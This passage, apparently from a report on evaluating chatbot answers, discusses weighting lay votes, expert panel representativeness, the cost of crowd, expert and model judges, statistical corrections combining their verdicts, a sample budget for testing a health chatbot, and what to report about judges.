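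Reweighting topics doesn't change who voted. The medical votes on Arena come from people who chose to visit the site, and giving those votes more weight doesn't make the voters more like patients or correct their mistakes. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers to mathematics questions in Arena's data. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74 percent of the time.

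### Choosing the target population

The target in the invented example was 28 percent young, 34 percent middle-aged and 38 percent older. If the company's current users were instead 50 percent young, 35 percent middle-aged and 15 percent older, A would get 52 percent of the weighted vote. The same votes would then put A slightly ahead among users but behind in the wider population, and an evaluator could report whichever result was more convenient.

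The claim determines which population the weights should match. To support "our users prefer A", the weights should match current users, who are a selected group because people who disliked the product have left. A government that plans to offer a chatbot to everyone needs weights that match the public, including people who have avoided chatbots.

An evaluator can weight lay judges to represent users by counting either people or messages. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, reports that similar shares of American men and women use chatbots but that men use them more often. Men and women would therefore get about equal weight in a count of people, but men would get more in a count of messages. Counting people makes more sense for a claim about how many users are satisfied, and counting messages for an estimate of how many bad answers a chatbot gives in a day.

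Weighting targets also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, growth in chatbot use increasingly comes from outside the United States. In OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places in the first quarter of 2026, and Japan rose eight. A company that weights judges' votes to match last year's users may be tuning its chatbot for people who will soon be a smaller part of its market.

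Nobody chooses a target population for Arena's overall ranking, so whoever votes determines it. The tool by Jung and colleagues lets the people who select a model for their organization choose it. They may know its users well, but they may also pick weights that suit a narrow goal, as the researchers acknowledge. The best safeguard is to publish the results for each group along with the weighted total, so that anyone who prefers another target can recalculate the total.

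### When the majority is wrong for the minority

Even with correct weights, large groups can outvote small ones. Jung and colleagues warn that pooled votes may reflect the values of "more active or dominant groups", especially on political questions. Their own data support this only indirectly. In 81 battles over political or historical disputes, answers that supported one side beat answers that presented several views 54 percent of the time, which could easily be chance. Since the data don't identify the voters, we can't tell whether one group was behind those wins.

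Khalaf and colleagues found clearer evidence by comparing votes in different languages. For each of the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random favored opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time. For example, voters who wrote in languages other than English often preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. Chance probably exaggerates the figures, because these are the most extreme pairs. Still, the overall ranking that a Polish user reads mostly reflects the preferences of people who wrote in English.

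Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from PRISM's American participants, let each sample pick its favorite model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. When 100 white people chose, the model suited the population slightly better on average than when a representative 100 chose, but it suited people who were not white less well. Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45 percent of the conversations in which it appeared, against at most three others.

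Khalaf and colleagues propose protecting the worst-served group directly. Their method chooses a mix of models, each with a certain probability of answering, and scores the mix by its lowest win rate against any rival in any group. On Arena's data, the usual version, which pools all the votes, picked Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the protective version spread the probability over four models. On votes not used to choose the mix, the protective version improved results for the worst-served language groups and made them slightly worse for the best-served ones. The same happened with ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

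The method is more useful for finding out which models serve a neglected group than for running a chatbot. A company can see that a question is in Polish and always use the model that suits Polish speakers, so a one-in-four chance of getting that model is of little use to them. The method also protects only the groups that the evaluator has defined. On Arena's data, these can only be language groups, so the method can't protect people who are ill.

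Where people differ only in taste, letting each choose a style is usually better than a vote. A vote can also approve a harmful change, even if the panel is perfectly weighted. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from asking how old a child is before it gives advice. Most parents have children past infancy and would welcome the quicker answer, so the panel would approve the change, although it puts newborns at risk. A large majority shouldn't be able to impose a serious risk on a few people for a small gain. The company should first test whether each version is safe for the most vulnerable users, and ask the panel to choose only among versions that pass.

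### Whom the experts represent

Expert panels are often narrower than lay ones. Three psychiatrists set the reference standard in the study of mental health replies, and the three specialists who judged answers about bowel disease also co-wrote the paper. The clinicians who vote on MedArena are volunteers, like Arena's visitors, so they may be more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

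Representation matters less for experts when the question has a single right answer. Giving water to a newborn is dangerous in every country, so a panel of physicians from one hospital can judge advice about it. But much good advice depends on where the patient lives, because medicines, guidelines and emergency services differ between countries. A British panel could approve advice to see a general practitioner, which is useless to someone whose nearest clinic is a day's journey away. Some of the questions that Hamna and colleagues collected from a working chatbot were about Indian government health schemes, which few foreign physicians would know.

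Experts can also differ in their values, and with a small panel it is hard to tell whose values the judgments reflect. Each of the five Indian health organizations nominated one person to speak for it. One organization favored reassuring answers, even if they were slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete answers with references. Because each organization had only one representative, the difference could come from the organization, the communities it serves or the individual.

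HealthBench's panel is much broader, with 262 physicians covering 60 countries. But that is only about four per country if each physician is counted once, too few to show whether physicians in different countries judge differently. The panel can still catch some advice that would fail abroad, provided that the physicians see questions from places they know.

Matching experts to the users' countries and specialties, and reporting where the experts trained, where they practice and how the evaluator found them, is more useful than weighting experts by their numbers in the profession. Such weighting would rarely help, since a mistaken belief that most physicians share would still determine the result. If experts disagree because their countries follow different guidelines, the evaluator should keep their verdicts separate.

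## Setting the budget and dividing the work between lay raters and experts

A specialist's rating can cost ten to forty times as much as a lay rater's. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on how often lay raters are wrong and whether they tend to make the same mistakes, which collecting more lay ratings would not correct.

### What a judgment costs

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to compare pairs of answers that people and GPT-4o had written from search results. Workers said which answer was better on seven qualities, such as how easy it was to follow. Each questionnaire covered 15 pairs, took 25 minutes on average and paid $5.50, or about 37 cents a pair. Five workers judged each of the 1,352 pairs, so their pay came to about $2,480. A pilot, platform fees and tax brought the total cost of the study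 to $3,672.54, or about 54 cents for each worker's judgment of a pair.

Some of that money bought judgments the researchers didn't use. They rejected questionnaires finished in under ten minutes and had other people redo them. They then estimated each worker's competence and dropped roughly the weakest quarter of the workers. If a quarter of the judgments were dropped too, each remaining judgment cost about 72 cents. Agreement among the workers (alpha) rose from 0.19 to 0.41, but some of that rise was inevitable because the method infers competence from how well a worker's answers agree with the others'.

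The workers did not judge whether the answers were factually correct, because that would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. The price of 72 cents therefore covers only judgments of qualities that lay people can see.

Scoring answers one at a time would have been cheaper than comparing them in pairs. To rank six answers, a worker needs either 15 comparisons, which come to about $8.15 at this study's prices, or six scores, which come to about $5.23. But alpha for the scores was only 0.21, even without the weakest workers.

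Online panels cost about the same as crowd workers. Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of 42.857 percent for companies, or a third for universities and nonprofits (*What is your pricing?*). At the $12 rate, a company therefore pays about $17 an hour in total.

Prices for specialists vary much more. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, gives an average rate of $90 an hour, slightly more than the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. About a year ago, Mercor's listing *Medical Expert* offered physicians $130 to $150 an hour to develop and evaluate medical AI, plus a $30 bonus for top performers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards,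 shows that on December 4, 2026, typical rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

The evaluator pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts contractors' share of Mercor's revenue at 60 to 70 percent. If that share applies to everyone Mercor places, and if other recruiters keep a similar cut, the costs look roughly like this:

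| Judge | Pay per hour | Cost to the evaluator per hour | Cost of a five-minute judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay panelist, hired by a company | $12 | $17 | $1.43 |
| Average Mercor expert | $90 | $129–150 | $11–13 |
| Physician | $130–150 | $186–250 | $15–21 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $571–667 | $48–56 |

Five minutes is enough to judge a short answer, but a physician who looks up a dose and writes down a reason may need ten. Some researchers pay experts far less than the rates in the table. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave dietitians and psychologists a $75 gift card for 25 comparisons with brief explanations, or $3 each. At the physician rates, $3 buys about a minute, so many of these experts probably took part out of interest, which a company that needs thousands of judgments can't count on.

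### The cost of a usable judgment

The hourly rate leaves out recruitment, training, checking and discarded work. A more realistic figure is

cost per usable judgment = (pay + fees) / share of judgments kept + fixed costs / number of judgments kept

The second part can add a lot to the cost of each judgment when an expert panel is small. Suppose three physicians, each paid $200 an hour, practice with the instructions for 90 minutes. That costs $900 before they judge any answers, which adds 90 cents to each judgment if they make 1,000 but $9 if they make only 100.

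Checking takes staff time too, partly because workers can have a chatbot do the job. Gienapp and colleagues also hired people to write answers, and they replayed a recording of every worker's typing to look for pasted text. They had 86 answers redone to get 903 usable ones. It is harder to catch a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, because choosing an answer involves little typing to replay.

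Experts may also lose interest. In *Comparing Experts and Novices for AI Data Work*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers and experienced volunteer counselors various tasks to improve a chatbot. The crowd workers enjoyed the interactive tasks, while the counselors found the work tedious and repetitive. An evaluator who gives a physician 300 similar answers should expect some careless verdicts near the end, and should vary the order between physicians so that the same answers don't always come last.

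Using volunteers saves little beyond the judges' pay. Someone still has to run the website, pay for two answers to every prompt (even if the visitor leaves without voting), and look for spam and organized voting. The evaluator also can't tell volunteers what to ask or how soon to vote. Clinicians cast MedArena's 1,571 votes at about 200 a month. At $30 each, those votes would have cost about $47,000, so volunteers save a lot of money for researchers who can wait, but a company that has to choose a version within days would have to pay judges.

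### Many lay judgments or a few expert ones

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what percentage of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Two things can make the estimate wrong. *Bias* is the gap that would remain even with unlimited judgments, for example because lay raters keep accepting a kind of error they can't see. *Variance* measures how much individual verdicts differ from one another, and its effect shrinks as judgments accumulate:

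expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of judgments

The typical error is the square root of this result. For a yes-or-no verdict, the variance is highest when half the answers pass, at 0.25.

Take an invented case with a budget of $3,000, in which a lay judgment costs $1 and an expert judgment $30. Each judgment concerns a different answer, the variance is 0.25, and the experts' verdict is the standard, so their bias is zero by definition. The lay raters' estimate is 10 percentage points too high. The money buys either 3,000 lay judgments or 100 expert ones:

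lay error = √(0.10² + 0.25 / 3,000) = 0.100, or 10 points

expert error = √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The experts' estimate is twice as accurate with a thirtieth of the judgments. For lay raters to do better, their bias would have to be below about 4.9 points. That limit depends on the budget:

| Budget | Lay error with a bias of 10 points | Expert error | Lay raters do better if their bias is below |
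|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10.4 points | 15.8 points | 15.5 points |
| $3,000 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| $30,000 | 10.0 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

A budget of $300 buys only ten expert verdicts, so few that even a badly biased lay panel does better. As the budget grows, experts can give more verdicts and their average becomes more reliable, but adding lay raters doesn't remove the bias they share. By $30,000, almost any lay bias is enough to make experts the better choice. Evaluators who spend a bigger budget on more lay raters would therefore often do better to hire experts.

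Assuming that the experts are unbiased is generous. If all 100 judgments came from the strictest of the psychiatrists who rated mental health replies, the result would reflect that psychiatrist's strictness, and another 1,000 judgments from the same person wouldn't remove it. Buying 20 judgments from each of five experts is better than buying 100 from one, even though training five people costs more.

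If the evaluator only wants to compare two models, any bias the models share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With half the budget spent on each model, the error in the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 1,500), or 1.8 points, for lay raters and √(2 × 0.25 / 50), or 10 points, for experts. Lay raters now do better unless their bias differs between the two models by more than about 9.8 points.

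But lay raters' bias can easily differ between models. If they overlook false claims, they overrate the model that makes more of them. A version tuned on lay approval will probably have more of the faults that lay raters miss. Lay raters are more likely to be equally biased about two versions that differ in tone than about two that differ in how they find their facts.

### Correcting lay verdicts with a small expert sample

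An evaluator can also have lay raters judge many answers, have experts judge a few of the same ones, and use the difference to correct the lay result:

corrected average = lay average + average of (expert verdict − lay verdict) on the answers both judged

An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. If lay raters accept 70 percent of answers, but the experts' acceptance rate is 10 points lower on the answers both groups rated, the corrected rate is 60 percent. This correction removes the lay bias but adds noise because the shared sample is small.

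The $3,000 pays for 600 lay judgments and 80 expert ones, so that 520 answers get a lay verdict only and 80 get both. (The lay average comes from the 520.) Whether this beats 100 expert judgments depends on how the lay raters come to be 10 points too generous. The variance of the differences is the share of answers on which the groups disagree, minus the square of the average difference:

| | Scattered mistakes | One-sided mistakes |
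|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that lay raters wrongly accept | 15% | 10% |
| Share of all answers that lay raters wrongly reject | 5% | 0% |
| Average expert-minus-lay difference | −10 points | −10 points |
| Variance of the differences | 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 |
| Error after correction | √(0.25/520 + 0.19/80) = 5.3 points | √(0.25/520 + 0.09/80) = 4.0 points |

The lay average has the same error in both columns. The correction does clearly better than spending the whole budget on experts when lay raters differ from experts only by missing some errors, but slightly worse when their mistakes are scattered. At these prices and with this bias, it does better only if the two groups disagree on fewer than about 17 percent of answers. If the lay verdicts were unrelated to the experts', as in SummEval, the error would be about 8 points.

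Combining lay and expert ratings is worthwhile when the lay ratings rise and fall with the expert ratings from answer to answer. Similar averages don't show whether they do, but a small pilot in which both groups judge the same answers will show this before the main spending begins.

Survey statisticians have long used this approach, which they call double sampling with a difference estimator. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, in which a model's predictions usually take the place of the lay verdicts. A refinement called PPI++ gives the cheap verdicts less weight when they track the expensive ones poorly. With the best weight, the errors in the table would fall to about 4.6 and 3.6 points, so lay verdicts would help somewhat even when their mistakes are scattered. If the lay verdicts are worthless, they get zero weight,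 and the evaluator has only the 80 expert judgments and an error of 5.6 points, a little worse than if the whole budget had gone to experts.

The shared answers have to be a random sample. Sending experts only the answers that lay raters flagged is a good way to find faults, but it gives no information about the errors in answers that lay raters passed, which the correction is meant to address.

### Model judges as stand-ins for experts

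A language model can also supply the cheap judgments. Gienapp and colleagues paid $44.70 for 10,556 judgments by GPT-4o, less than half a cent each. Agreement between these judgments and the crowd's was barely better than chance, with an alpha between 0 and 0.16. Studies that compare models with experts have found very different results.

The favorable evidence comes from law and finance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,100 questions, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. Nearly half of the legal questions and about a quarter of the financial ones are written from a non-expert's viewpoint. On 101 of the questions, two experts and three models marked which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was about 0.60 for two of the models and 0.54 for the third, compared with 0.59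 between the experts themselves.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues got a worse result in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field and collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer to each question in their field:

| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
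|---|---|---|
| Model judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Model judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Model judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |

A coin toss would agree half the time, so 64 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.28, and the experts' overall 73 percent to at most about 0.46. Telling the model to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points, which may reflect a single question out of 25.

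Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the model agreed with lay users because developers had trained it mostly on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. In their written reasons, dietitians and psychologists objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that told someone what disorder they probably had. The model often missed such harms and gave credit for detail. Psychologists sometimes preferred the shorter answer because too much information could worry the client.

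GPT-4 was an old model even in 2024, and the two studies cover different fields, but the most important difference between them is probably the task. In PRBench, experts had listed what a good answer must contain, and a separate expert had accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria. The model only had to check whether each item was there. In the other study, the model had to judge answers without such criteria. Chi and colleagues' model judges, which used a checklist to rate flattery, also agreed fairly well with trained raters. Current models may be better at judging without criteria, but an evaluator should test that on the subject at hand before relying on it.

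Even a model that matches experts as well as they match one another can replace only one expert. Its mistakes recur in every answer of the same kind, so 10,000 of its verdicts have almost no variance and all of its bias. The remedy is the same correction as for lay raters. Suppose the evaluator spends $2,850 on 95 expert judgments and $150 on a model that judges those answers and 5,000 others. Suppose also that the model is neither too strict nor too lenient overall. If half the answers pass, a kappa of 0.60 means that the model and the experts disagree on 20 percent of them:

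error = √(0.25 / 5,000 + 0.20 / 95) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

That error is only slightly smaller than the 5 points from experts alone. With disagreement on 36 percent of answers, as in dietetics, the error would be 6.2 points. A model judge saves much less expert time than one would expect from its price, unless it agrees with experts more closely than experts usually agree with one another.

Experts' written reasons may make a model that predicts their verdicts more accurate. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed models a few of a trained rater's past verdicts along with the rater's explanations, and the models predicted that rater's other verdicts up to 9.9 percentage points better than without them. Adding recordings of how the raters had clicked through the task often made the predictions worse. The raters were judging general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is not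 yet known whether a physician's explanations would work as well.

### Giving each group its own questions

It is often better to ask lay raters, experts and models different questions, rather than the same one as in all of these calculations. In Sun and colleagues' study, crowd workers did about as well as experienced counselors at correcting how the chatbot had classified a user's statement, which takes only ordinary understanding of language, but the counselors wrote better and more original lines of dialogue. An evaluator can therefore have experts write the criteria and let others check answers against the plainly worded ones.

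*COACH meets QUORUM* divides the work three ways. COACH is a system that gives lifestyle advice to users of a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer, and QUORUM is the scheme for evaluating it:

| Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users of the app | Whether the advice fitted their situation, whether they would follow it, its tone and its length | 3.9 to 4.3 out of 5 |
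| 6 cancer information specialists | Whether the general advice was correct, its tone and its length | 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 |
| 2 developers | Whether 66 claims about the user matched the diary, and whether 31 pieces of advice came from the approved database | 79% matched; 78% came from the database |

Users and specialists gave satisfied ratings even though about a fifth of the claims about users' own diaries were wrong. The specialists couldn't see these errors because privacy rules barred them from reading the diaries. The users could have checked, but few people reread three weeks of entries to see whether they slept better after exercise. The developers could find the errors without special knowledge of cancer or the users' lives because they had the diaries open and were assigned to compare the claims with them line by line.

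This is a good argument for dividing the work by what each group can look up as well as what it knows. The figures are rough because the developers checked answers to only ten questions. They also defined advice from outside the database strictly, so the system was marked at fault if it named nuts and yogurt as examples of protein-rich food when the database had not. Without such cases, the share fell from 22 to 11 percent, and the developers found nothing harmful in the rest.

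*COACH meets QUORUM* recommends averaging the scores within each group for a quick overview. Evaluators should use these averages carefully, because the developers' average would combine the 79 percent with a 97 percent for finding the relevant diary entries, which could make a system with many false claims look acceptable.

Another way to divide the work is by stage. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues propose having model judges eliminate the worst of many versions and experts judge the rest. The model judges might eliminate a version the experts would have liked, such as one that gives short answers. Sending the experts one or two rejected versions as well would show whether this is happening.

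### A plan for a health chatbot

Suppose a company wants to release one of ten new versions of a health chatbot and has $40,000 to pay judges. The prices are invented but close to those above: $200 for an hour of a physician's time, $30 for a physician's judgment, and $1 to $4 for a lay rater's task.

| Step | Who does it | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write criteria for 160 user questions, plus 40 emergency questions and the cases for step 7 | Physicians | 60 hours | $12,000 |
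| 2. Pilot on 100 answers | Three physicians and three lay raters per answer | 300 judgments each | $9,300 |
| 3. Screen the ten versions | Model judge, using the criteria | 1,600 answers | $200 |
| 4. Judge the best version on correctness and safety | Physicians | 160 answers to new user questions, and 40 emergency answers judged twice | $7,200 |
| 5. Read an answer and say what they would do next | Lay people | Three readers for each of 160 answers | $960 |
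| 6. Choose between the old and the new version | Users, on their own questions | As many votes as the site collects | $1,000 |
| 7. Decide what to do about a described health problem | Lay people, half with the chatbot and half with web search | 1,200 people | $4,800 |
| Reserve for rejected work and second opinions | | | $4,540 |

The user questions in steps 1 and 4 are random samples from the chatbot's conversations. The physicians in step 4 see whatever the user has told the chatbot about their age, illnesses and medicines. They need new questions because the best-scoring of the ten versions probably did well partly by luck on the first set.

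Despite its apparent expense, the company needs the pilot to learn how it can use the model judge and lay raters. If the model judge disagrees with physicians too often, the company should rewrite the criteria before step 3. If lay raters' ratings closely match physicians' on some quality, lay raters can take over part of that work next time, with a correction.

If about 90 percent of the 160 answers in step 4 pass, the typical error in that pass rate is √(0.09 / 160), or 2.4 percentage points. The 40 emergency questions allow a much weaker conclusion, because the chatbot could pass all of them and still fail about 7 percent of such questions. The company should therefore treat any failure on these questions as a reason to stop and fix the fault, whatever the other steps show.

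In step 5, each reader sees only one answer, and a staff member compares what the reader says they would do with what the answer recommended. Step 6 measures only liking. Its $1,000 pays for running the vote, and the company should weight the votes to match its users. Step 7 is the outcome test, and with 600 people in each group it can detect a difference of about eight percentage points.

About 70 percent of the money goes to physicians, although they are only a small share of the people involved. With only $3,000, the company should test one claim rather than shrink every row by the same proportion, which would leave each step with too few judgments to show anything. A hundred physician judgments would give a rough estimate of how often the answers are acceptable, but the company couldn't make any claims about whether people understand the answers or benefit from them.

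### What to report about the judges

Readers of a published score can't tell what it means without knowing who gave it. An evaluator should report:

- who the judges were, including their training, specialty and country, how the evaluator found them, and any ties to the developer
- whether they asked the questions themselves, and if not, what they knew about the person who did
- the exact wording of what they had to judge, and whether they knew that a chatbot wrote the answers
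- the number of judges, of answers, and of judgments per answer
- pay and average time per judgment
- how many judgments the evaluator discarded, by what rule, and how the result changes if they stay in
- agreement within each group and between groups, with the raw percentages beside any kappa or alpha
- for a model judge, its name and version, its instructions, who wrote its criteria, and how well it agreed with experts on a random sample of the same answers
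- any weights, and the population they are meant to match
- every individual verdict, with names removed, so that others can redo the calculations
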